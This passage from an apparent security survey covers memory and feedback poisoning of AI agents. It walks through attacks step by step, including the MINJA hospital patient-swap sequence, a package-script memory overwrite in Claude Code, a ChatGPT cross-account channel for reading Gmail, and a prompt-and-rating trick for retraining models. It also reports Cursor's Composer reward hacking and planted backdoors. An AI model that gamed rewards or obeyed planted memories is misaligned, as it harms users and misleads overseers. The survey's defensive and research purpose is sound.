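The ranges cover six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate for related tasks, at 60%. It had kept out nearly all of these memories, but it acted on most of them once they were stored. It was much less cautious about its own notes than about documents.

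With all three stages combined, attacks on actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated tasks. An operator who tests an agent with a few general questions could easily miss a false memory that would take effect the first time someone exported a file.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The attacks were chosen from those that had already worked in the laboratory, so the counts confirm that commercial products can be affected but are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed.

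### Attacks tuned to the whole process

Improving one stage of a memory poisoning attack can weaken another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four earlier attacks in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. Adding wording to match likely future questions lowered the share of malicious content that entered memory intact from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory system then reworded what it saved, removing some of the matching phrases and reducing the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

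This interference accidentally gives defenders some protection, and Zang and colleagues tested how much of that protection would remain against a more careful attacker. Their attack adjusts the text for all three stages together, using the attacker's own copies of common agent software and never contacting the target.

The attack was tested on 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system. On average, the agent stored the attacker's meaning in memory in 76.1% of attempts, retrieved a memory derived from the text for a later question in 94.2%, and did what the attacker wanted in 73.4%. The retrieval rate is higher than the storage rate because it includes memories that had lost the harmful part. The 73.4% is the success rate for the whole attack, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the other two rates. The best earlier attack reached 54.3% in the same tests, and agents that had read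 nothing malicious produced the attacker's result 0.35% of the time.

The attack still succeeded in 58% to 64% of attempts when the target used an agent framework, memory system and models that the attacker had not practised on. A company therefore wouldn't be much safer if it kept its choice of software secret.

A large memory did not protect the agents much either. With 3,000 harmless memories stored, including the correct answers, attacks still succeeded between 59% and 69% of the time. History seems to have had a stronger effect in MemoryDojo because Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many on other subjects, while Zang and colleagues always tested with a question on the attacker's chosen topic. Old notes crowd out planted text that is only loosely relevant to the task, but they do much less against text written for that topic.

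Retrieving fewer memories made more difference. When the agent retrieved one memory instead of five, the attack's success rate fell to between 34% and 39%, though an agent that retrieves only one also loses much of the benefit of having memories. Against eight defences that the attacker didn't know about, success rates were 41% to 66%.

Zang and colleagues tested their own version of the sleeper attack alongside other earlier methods, and it succeeded in 35.7% of attempts on average. Pulipaka and colleagues had reported success rates between 41% and 74% on related questions for false memories about conversation. The two teams used different memory software, models and tasks, so an operator with another combination should expect a different rate.

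### Companies that write themselves into memory

The best-documented cases outside the laboratory come from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were using "summarise with AI" buttons to give assistants an explicit instruction to remember, the first of the four channels. The model receives the pre-filled request as something the user typed, so a defence that only stops it from obeying commands hidden in documents would not apply.

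Microsoft found the prompts by examining links in email traffic. The 31 companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising copy. Anyone can add such a button with freely available tools, including a package called CiteMET. Microsoft says the tools' makers promote them as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

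Some of these sites also have comments and forums. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust the whole site may also trust whatever strangers post there. A company that plants a recommendation for itself could therefore unknowingly help a later attacker.

Microsoft's count doesn't show what such a memory does once an assistant has stored it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested a similar question by having six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from identical search results, with different memories about the user. A memory stating that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Hagar put the memories in place directly, and nobody has published the share of button clicks that leave a lasting memory, which is the figure needed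 to connect the two results. The wording of the memories also differed, and a user's stated preference may influence a model more than a note that some company is trustworthy.

Criminals seem to have made less use of the method. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most demonstrations still come from researchers and that attackers have not adopted it broadly. That fits Microsoft's finding that every case it saw involved a real business. But attacks could also be going unnoticed because, as Kasabji points out, a poisoned memory may involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find.

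Some planted memories do harm without promoting anything or stating anything false. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models a local news article with one visible line added for AI assistants. The user asked only for a two-line summary. Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved a memory in every trial that the user liked very short answers and did not want warnings. GPT-6 Luna saved a preference for short answers in 13% of trials but never mentioned warnings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved neither preference.

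The models then answered questions about 100 everyday decisions. With the planted preference in memory, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the added line. Almost none of these answers indicated that anything was missing. One user with an attached garage wanted to keep a generator out of the rain. Gemini's answer without the planted preference opened by warning against running it indoors or in the garage, but its whole answer with the preference in memory was "Under an eave or awning."

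GPT-6 Luna's and Claude Haiku 5.5's answers did not change, so a model can summarise a page without adopting the requests on it. For the models that did adopt them, the usual advice to review an assistant's saved memories may not help much, because Cahyono's planted entry looks like an ordinary preference. A user who found it might assume they had once asked for it. At the fictional Northgate, where support staff share one memory, each might assume that a colleague had asked for it.

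## Shared memory: when one user's input reaches other users and agents

Support staff at the fictional Northgate share one agent memory so that a repair one of them learns about on Monday is available to the rest on Tuesday, but a false entry spreads the same way. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on protecting shared memories, contrasts them with a fixed index of company policies. An agent typically adds to its memory after every interaction, so anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to change what it tells other people.

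To poison a private memory, an attacker must get the victim's agent to read a malicious email or web page. When users share a memory, an ordinary user can poison it by asking questions in their own session, and the poisoned memory can then affect a colleague who has never opened anything that user wrote.

### How memories come to be shared

Some organisations share a memory between users on purpose. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants in Slack and Discord that pick out facts from a group's conversation and save them to a common store. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can influence what the assistant later tells the others.

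Agents that work together often share memory too. In AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, all members of a group chat read the same history. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that one poisoned entry in that history affects every agent at once, and that developers often neglect to separate agents' memories because sharing is convenient.

Agents working in a team can treat one another's conclusions as evidence. Suppose the support agent at Northgate, an invented company, reads a forum post that falsely promises five-year refunds on a boiler, and saves the five-year period as a fact. The sales agent, which has never seen the post, finds the saved note, takes it for a colleague's finding and quotes it to a customer. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls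 this mixing of untrusted and trusted material "trust laundering".

Some evidence suggests that agents are easier to mislead this way. A separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries from other agents or from tools did so more often than entries from a user's own messages.

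Agents can still share information when their memory is turned off. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which some agents without a memory interface passed goals to later agents through shared files. A cache or file server that nobody thinks of as memory can also connect separate accounts by accident.

### From edited records to ordinary questions

Early work assumed that the attacker could already edit the agent's stored data. *AgentPoison* (2024) placed malicious records in the memories or document collections of three agents built for autonomous driving, question answering and medical record search. On each agent, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. The attack also relied on a trigger phrase in the user's request, whose wording an outsider rarely controls.

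*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes both requirements. It needs only an ordinary user's questions and a memory that all users share. Each record in that memory pairs a past question with the reasoning the agent used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the three to five records with the most similar questions and uses them as worked examples.

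In a hospital, the attack would go as follows:

1. The attacker picks two patients, A and B, and aims to make the agent return B's data whenever someone asks about A.
2. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now under B's number. If the agent accepts this, it starts its reasoning by switching to B, and saves the question and the reasoning together.
3. The attacker asks more questions about A and gradually shortens the note. The agent retrieves its own earlier records, copies their pattern, and keeps switching to B with less and less prompting.
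4. Eventually the attacker asks without any note. The new record pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning about B.
5. A doctor asks something similar about A. The agent retrieves the bad records, follows them, and returns B's prescriptions.

The note has to disappear because the search compares questions, and a doctor's question is more similar to a plain question about A than to one with an odd claim attached. By the last record, the false claim appears only in reasoning that the agent wrote.

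The medical agent saves every completed query, so the doctor's session could add one more bad example, like the copies that Yang and colleagues found in MemoryDojo. The shopping agent that Dong and colleagues tested saves only tasks that satisfied the user, but during the attack that user is the attacker.

### What MINJA achieved

In each of six settings, Dong and colleagues ran nine experiments, each with a different pair of items to swap. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 honest questions on other subjects. The injection rate is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the attacker's reasoning. The attack success rate is the share of later questions about the victim item for which the agent produced that reasoning again.

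| Agent's task | What the attacker swapped | Model | Injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MIMIC-III) | One patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records (eICU) | One medication for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | One product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | One product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
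| Multiple-choice questions | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success. GPT-4o was no harder to attack than the older GPT-4, though both are now well behind current models.

Average accuracy on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage points on the medical and shopping tasks, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would have seen nothing wrong there. Average accuracy fell by ten points on the multiple-choice questions.

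Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to flag malicious questions. When the prompt described the trick of moving one patient's data to another, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about patients, but none of the 225 in the shopping and multiple-choice tests. With a general prompt to flag anything risky, it flagged 123 of the 135 but also 34 of 50 harmless questions, and it missed most of the attacks on the shopping and multiple-choice agents.

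### How much depends on what the memory already holds

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested whether MINJA would work under less favourable conditions. They used a medical records agent whose memory all staff share and tried to redirect questions about one patient to another. They repeated the attack with 50 versions of the false note.

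In the first test the memory was empty. In the others it held six honest records, two of them about the patient under attack.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved, at most | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

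When the agent retrieved three records, adding a handful of honest records to its memory cut the attack's success rate from more than half to almost nothing. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made little difference at that setting. Retrieving more records brought the poisoned ones back into the context. The tests with five and ten retrieved records used four attack questions. With six honest records and four poisoned ones, an agent that retrieves ten may be reading its whole memory.

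These results contradict MINJA less than they seem to. In the original experiments, the medical agent also began with four legitimate records and other users kept adding more, but the added records came from questions that didn't concern the item under attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of such questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on the patient data but stayed near or above 90% on the medication and shopping data. They suggest that questions about patients are short and alike, so records about other patients crowd out the poisoned ones.

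Legitimate records therefore seem to weaken the attack when they closely resemble the victim's question. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital's millions of records to make the attack very difficult. That is plausible for a patient staff ask about every day, but an attacker could choose a patient nobody has asked about yet. Their test used only one pair of patients, so it is stronger evidence that the contents of memory affect the attack than it is of how well protected a large hospital would be.

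### A trust score that approved the poison

Sunil and colleagues then tested a two-layer defence. The first layer is a guard model that screens questions and answers. The second gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer is correct, the code looks safe, and the text matches known attack wording. The agent saves only high-scoring entries. Scores fall as entries age, and the agent ignores any entry below a threshold.

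With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the second layer rejected all 23 candidate memories, so it let in nothing poisoned but also nothing useful. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0, so the later check would not have removed any of them.

The score partly depended on the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital wouldn't have. Even with those answers, the defence measured the model's confidence rather than the entry's safety. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a claimed change of patient number against a database the agent can't alter. Dong and colleagues point out another weakness of lowering trust in entries as they age, which is that an attacker can poison the memory just before the victim uses it.

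### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, across all of a developer's projects. The developer asks the agent to set up a downloaded project. The agent offers to install the software packages the project needs, and the developer approves. One package's installation script overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine and changes a setting so that an attacker's script runs before each prompt.

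In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those memory files into its system prompt, where they carried high authority. The poisoned agent recommended storing a secret access key directly in the project's shared source code, without a security warning. The change survived new sessions and reboots. The script also added a line that would have turned automatic memory back on if the developer had turned it off.

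Habler told Help Net Security that a single poisoned memory could spread across users and subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Cisco's published demonstration covers only one machine, and Cisco describes the spread of bad practices to team members only as a risk. Such spread is plausible, since colleagues' agents may read insecure code in a shared project and treat it as the project's convention, but the demonstration did not test it.

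Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer enter the system prompt. A Cisco researcher writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* called this the right fix for that path. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority but doesn't prevent it from being written. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts running under that account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Its position on scripts is reasonable up to a point, because a malicious script that can edit memory files can usually do other damage on the same machine.

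### A package service that connected ChatGPT accounts

On 8 September 2026 Check Point Research, part of a security company, published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes unintended sharing. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment for one conversation. Containers from different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they could all reach the same internal service for downloading software packages.

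That service let users attach short text, called metadata, to each package. According to ilsoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, each container's credentials let it write metadata as well as fetch packages. Check Point's researchers wrote a value from one account and read it from another. Longer data could be sent in pieces.

To read a victim's email, an attacker first had to plant an instruction in the victim's session telling ChatGPT to check the metadata for commands. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it: a prompt the victim pasted in, a shared conversation, or a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration. After that, any ordinary message could trigger the attack. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the visible question, fetched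 the hidden command, read the victim's connected Gmail account and left the results in the metadata for the attacker's session to collect.

The Cyber Express reports that ChatGPT's default settings automatically approved low-risk read actions, and that the only trace the researchers saw was a small label indicating that ChatGPT had used Gmail. The data never passed through the victim's browser or employer's network, so a web address filter like the one Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak would not have detected it.

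Check Point reported the problem in late June. OpenAI replied that it had already shut down that copy of the package service because of a separate security incident, so users didn't need to install a fix. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check Point's warning that other platforms may have the same design. If the containers only need to download packages, read-only credentials would close this channel with almost no drawbacks. Separating memories that people share on purpose has greater drawbacks.

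### Separate memory for each user

The simplest defence against a malicious colleague is to stop one user's entries from reaching another. MemLeak, a study by Lin and colleagues, examines agents that disclosed one user's memories to another because they searched a shared pool. In tests with synthetic users, each of three measures prevented this: giving every user a separate store, searching only entries labelled with the current user's name, and checking who owns each result before the model reads it. Poisoned entries would reach other users through the same shared searches, so these measures should also stop MINJA between accounts that are actually separate.

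They don't help if the attacker takes over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues note. *MemPoison* adds that attackers can still plant text in a web page or shared document that the victim's workplace assistant will read. That text then gets into the private memory through the write channels that Dash and colleagues identified.

Giving each user a separate memory also removes much of the reason for sharing one. Sunil and colleagues say that hospital staff share a memory because each person's queries are useful to the others. If the 12 support staff at the fictional Northgate each had a separate memory, the agent might have to learn the same boiler repair 12 times.

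The company would also have to decide whether to separate memory by support worker or by customer. Its outsiders are customers, and one support worker may deal with hundreds of them, so with a separate memory for each worker, a note from one customer's message could still affect the next customer. Using each note only for the customer it concerns would prevent that, and a detail such as a preferred contact time loses little usefulness this way. It doesn't work for a general lesson about boilers, which is useful only if the agent can apply it to other customers.

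### Review before an entry becomes common knowledge

An agent can save a general lesson as a private candidate that enters the common memory only after a check. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a version where software outside the model controls promotion. Trusted memory holds only structured entries with little authority, so the agent can't add free-form instructions to it. The paper acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive. For instance, an entry might record that a part fits a certain boiler but have no room for an engineer's explanation of when to ignore the manual.

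Human review also takes time. If the agent at the invented Northgate proposes 300 notes a week and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all would take ten hours. If 270 of them concern individual customers and stay with those customers' records, only the other 30 need review, which would take one hour. Staff would still have to wait for a new repair tip to be approved, which may matter when many boilers fail in the same cold week.

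The reviewer needs to check the claim itself. A well-written note about five-year refunds will look sensible on its own, just as poisoned entries earned perfect scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Comparing the note with the official policy would show whether it is correct.

### No extra credit for repeating one source

Agreement between agents is useful evidence only when the agents have separate reasons for what they say. Suppose three agents consult three unrelated sources, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three instead believe the same forum post, which also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is still 10%. A fourth agent that finds their three matching notes may nonetheless think the claim is well established.

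A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for memories conflicting with a consensus, has trouble with such cases. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that it compares lines of reasoning, which memories of plain facts don't contain. Any method that counts matching entries also has to deal with the MINJA attack, which fills memory with records that agree because they all come from one user.

Counting original sources is safer than counting agents or notes, as with votes in a document search. This depends on keeping provenance labels through each summary and each handover between agents. When the origin is missing, the system has to treat matching notes as possible copies.

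That caution also has drawbacks. If three engineers each test a repair in a different house but their notes don't record the tests, the agent will give the repair no more weight than one person's guess. Agents may also have to look up the same fact again in separate places, which takes time and money, and many facts about a private company are available in only one place.

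## Feedback channels: ratings and behaviour that retrain a model

At the fictional company Northgate, a false customer rating is harder to undo than a false note in the support agent's shared memory, which a manager can delete. Northgate retrains its support model on customers' thumbs-up ratings, and retraining changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to everyone. When an agent saves its own procedures in a file, someone can read and correct them, but a retrained model has no separate entry for a false rating that someone could delete. The company would have to return to an earlier version of the model, or train again without the bad ratings if it could identify them.

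### How use becomes training data

*Preference tuning* makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people liked and less likely to give the kinds they disliked. Some feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. The rest is implicit, and the operator infers a rating from what the user did next. A programmer who keeps a suggested edit has in effect approved it, and a customer who rephrases a question probably didn't like the first answer.

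Such inferences are rough. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. More than half of users' messages late in a conversation contained feedback on an earlier answer, most of it negative. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any, and it missed almost two-thirds of the actual feedback. A model trained on those labels would learn partly from noise, even without an attacker.

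Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, uses reinforcement learning (RL) to retrain its coding model Composer from live use. RL adjusts a model so that behaviour that earns rewards becomes more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results haven't got significantly worse. A full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

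In a comparison on live users, edits from the retrained model stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model is retrained quickly because training works best on data that the current version produced, and older data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward calculation, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems, the second after monitoring showed the model making fewer and fewer edits.

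No attacker caused either problem, but both show that live training will reinforce whatever its measurements reward, including behaviour its designers didn't intend. A user could in principle influence Composer by accepting only the edits they wanted it to repeat, but Jackson and colleagues report no such attempt, and each update uses so much data that one person would have little influence.

### Drift without an attacker

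Honest ratings can also move a model in a direction nobody wants. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

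Users can also praise answers for reasons other than quality. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When they read these requests, they saw that users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests it might have refused. In one of the two collections, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and users gave the praise to encourage the model to continue. These users probably weren't thinking about training, but a model trained to produce praised answers would still learn to comply with such requests.

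### An attack using only prompts and ratings

Most earlier research on poisoned preference data assumed that the attacker could write the model's answers as well as rate them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, limited their attacker to what an ordinary chatbot user can do, which is choose prompts and rate the answers the model writes.

The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce the false answer before rewarding it. To do this, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then clicks thumbs-up if it gives the false one and thumbs-down if it gives the true one. At the invented Northgate, a customer might have the support model choose between a refund period of 60 days and one of five years, and reward only the second. The customer hopes that after retraining, the model will say "five years" to people who simply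 ask about refunds.

Models follow such requests at rates that suit an attacker. The false statement appeared in 43% of answers from GPT-5, 47% from Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% from Zephyr-7B, which often added text of its own. The researchers used GPT-5 only in this test and did not retrain it.

### Why an answer of middling probability teaches most

The main experiments used *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, or KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A *loss* is a number that training tries to reduce. KTO's loss is the average, over all rated answers, of

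1 − σ( f · β · [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ] )

where

r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is +1 for a thumbs-up or −1 for a thumbs-down. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training. So r starts at zero, and if training doubles an answer's probability, r rises to log 2, or about 0.69. z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy overall on that prompt. The constant β controls how close the model should stay to the copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

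Training reduces the loss by making approved answers more likely than they were in the old model and disapproved answers less likely, relative to how much the model has changed overall.

A false answer that the model almost never gives is hard to reinforce, because the attacker rarely gets to rate it. One that it almost always gives has little room to become more likely. A simplified calculation shows where the best point lies. Suppose the model gives either the false answer, with probability p, or the true one. At the start of training, a thumbs-up on the false answer shifts the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The attacker gets that opportunity in a share p of attempts, so the average shift per attempt is proportional to

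p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0475 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, less than a fifth as much. A thumbs-down on the true answer adds the same average amount, so the total is still highest when p is 0.5. Asking the model to choose randomly between two answers brings p close to that value.

What the model learns from an odd prompt about random choices also has to carry over to an ordinary question. Hillel and colleagues tried adding the ordinary question to the end of the attack prompt, so that the model would associate the rewarded answer with that question.

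### What the ratings changed

The researchers mixed poisoned ratings with ratings from a public dataset, which stood in for those of honest users. They reported results for Zephyr-7B and checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. The false content included an invented African animal, financial news such as a sudden fall in the stock market, and code that connects to a financial service without checking the website's identity. In some tests the model chose between two answers, and in others it wrote its own.

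| False content | Poisoned ratings in the training data | Test | Share of answers with the attacker's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% with the question added |
| False news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 34% before; 81% after |
| False news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Choice of two | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 53% |
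| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented animal and false news | 100 to 2,000, in datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 | Open-ended | Model went back to its original answers |
| False facts, preliminary run | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

The results for open-ended facts matter as much as the rises in the first rows, because people usually ask a chatbot a question without supplying two possible answers. For open-ended questions, up to 2,000 poisoned ratings had no visible effect, and 5,000, half of all the training data, produced the false claim only 16% of the time. Preference tuning can still teach facts. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers to plain questions directly in the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended replies. An attacker limited to prompts and ratings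 seems to lose most of that effect because the model learns the false claim mainly in the context of a random choice.

Insecure code may have been easier to teach because the model already knew how to write it, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. If the pattern holds elsewhere, bad ratings at Northgate would be more likely to teach the support model to skip an order check, a shortcut it could already take, than to announce a five-year refund period. However, the 53% figure for choosing insecure code is only just over half, so the open-ended result is the more worrying of the two.

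The experiments also made the attack easier in some ways. The researchers assembled the poisoned examples themselves to imitate a hostile user's history, rather than sending ratings through a live service. No filtering or sampling removed any poisoned ratings before training. Commercial models are also much larger than the 7-billion-parameter models the researchers retrained, and may respond differently.

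### The weaker results under DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, learns from pairs of answers, where somebody preferred one to the other. Its loss is the average of

−log σ( β · [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] )

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. Only the difference between the two matters.

With 200 poisoned pairs among 2,000, the model chose the false claim about the invented animal in 11% of two-answer questions and stated it in 5% of open-ended replies. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but KTO had reached 51% and 65% in the same two-answer test. Their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but either way the effect was several times smaller than KTO's.

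A later experiment, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), had a similar outcome. It used DPO to train two models to be negative about AI whenever the subject came up, with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The attack succeeded on 30% of new prompts with one model and 7% with the other, up from 1% for each. Yet both models had learned the preference, since after training they assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative on about 99% of the poisoned pairs.

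The DPO loss can fall even when training makes the model give the attacker's preferred answer less often. Suppose that answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and its rival with 0.01. If training lowers these to 0.0008 and 0.0001, the attacker's answer becomes eight times as likely as its rival, and the loss falls sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's focus on relative preference explains their low rates.

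DPO is still vulnerable. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a small model that reads both images and text succeeded about 80% of the time on one task, with poisoned pairs making up 8% of the training data. The attacker supplied those pairs, which a person who only clicks on ratings cannot do.

### Whether honest ratings dilute the attack

A few hostile ratings can influence a model even when mixed with thousands of honest ones. In the false news experiment, 100 poisoned ratings were still effective among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model the same way, while honest ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. For example, a customer's approval of advice about a noisy boiler doesn't counteract poisoned ratings that promote a five-year refund period.

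Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested dilution on a much larger scale. They planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

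The pattern also appeared in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. A backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. In a separate test, continued training on clean data alone slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

The work by Souly and colleagues supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But they let the attacker write complete training examples and did not test ratings, so their figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many thumbs-up clicks an attacker needs.

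Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a higher threshold in *SilentCall*. They trained a coding agent to upload a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 training runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when those made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random starting point gave success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, so this is a narrower test of dilution.

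Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a second model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for them included the name Michael. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests included other names or no name, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They think the model learned from the ordinary lists that number lists alone did not go with German, so it connected German with the name. The effect disappeared when they replaced the ordinary lists with general instruction data.

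Other evidence, some of it directly about ratings, favours dilution. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues summarise, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general. Souly and colleagues taught a similar behaviour with a fixed number of examples, but they trained the model on complete harmful answers. In the earlier work, the ratings first trained a separate *reward model*, which learns to predict what people will prefer, and this extra step may make ratings a less effective way to teach the behaviour. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a mathematical proof that an attacker who adds false preferences to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them.

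The share of poisoned data does affect a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the text used to train models from scratch, and quality declined as the corrupted share grew. Later training on clean data can reduce the effects of poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, biased models towards particular companies during initial training and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the larger ones kept less than 15%. According to *Phantom Transfer* (2026), mixing in clean data can weaken an attack, but the defender needs enough data known to be clean. Ordinary customer ratings are not known to be clean, so they can't be used for this.

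Adding honest ratings is therefore poor protection against a narrow attack, though it may work better against an attempt to change a model's behaviour broadly. The number of ratings an attacker needs also depends heavily on the goal. A hundred ratings affected a choice between two news stories, while 5,000 barely affected answers about open-ended facts.

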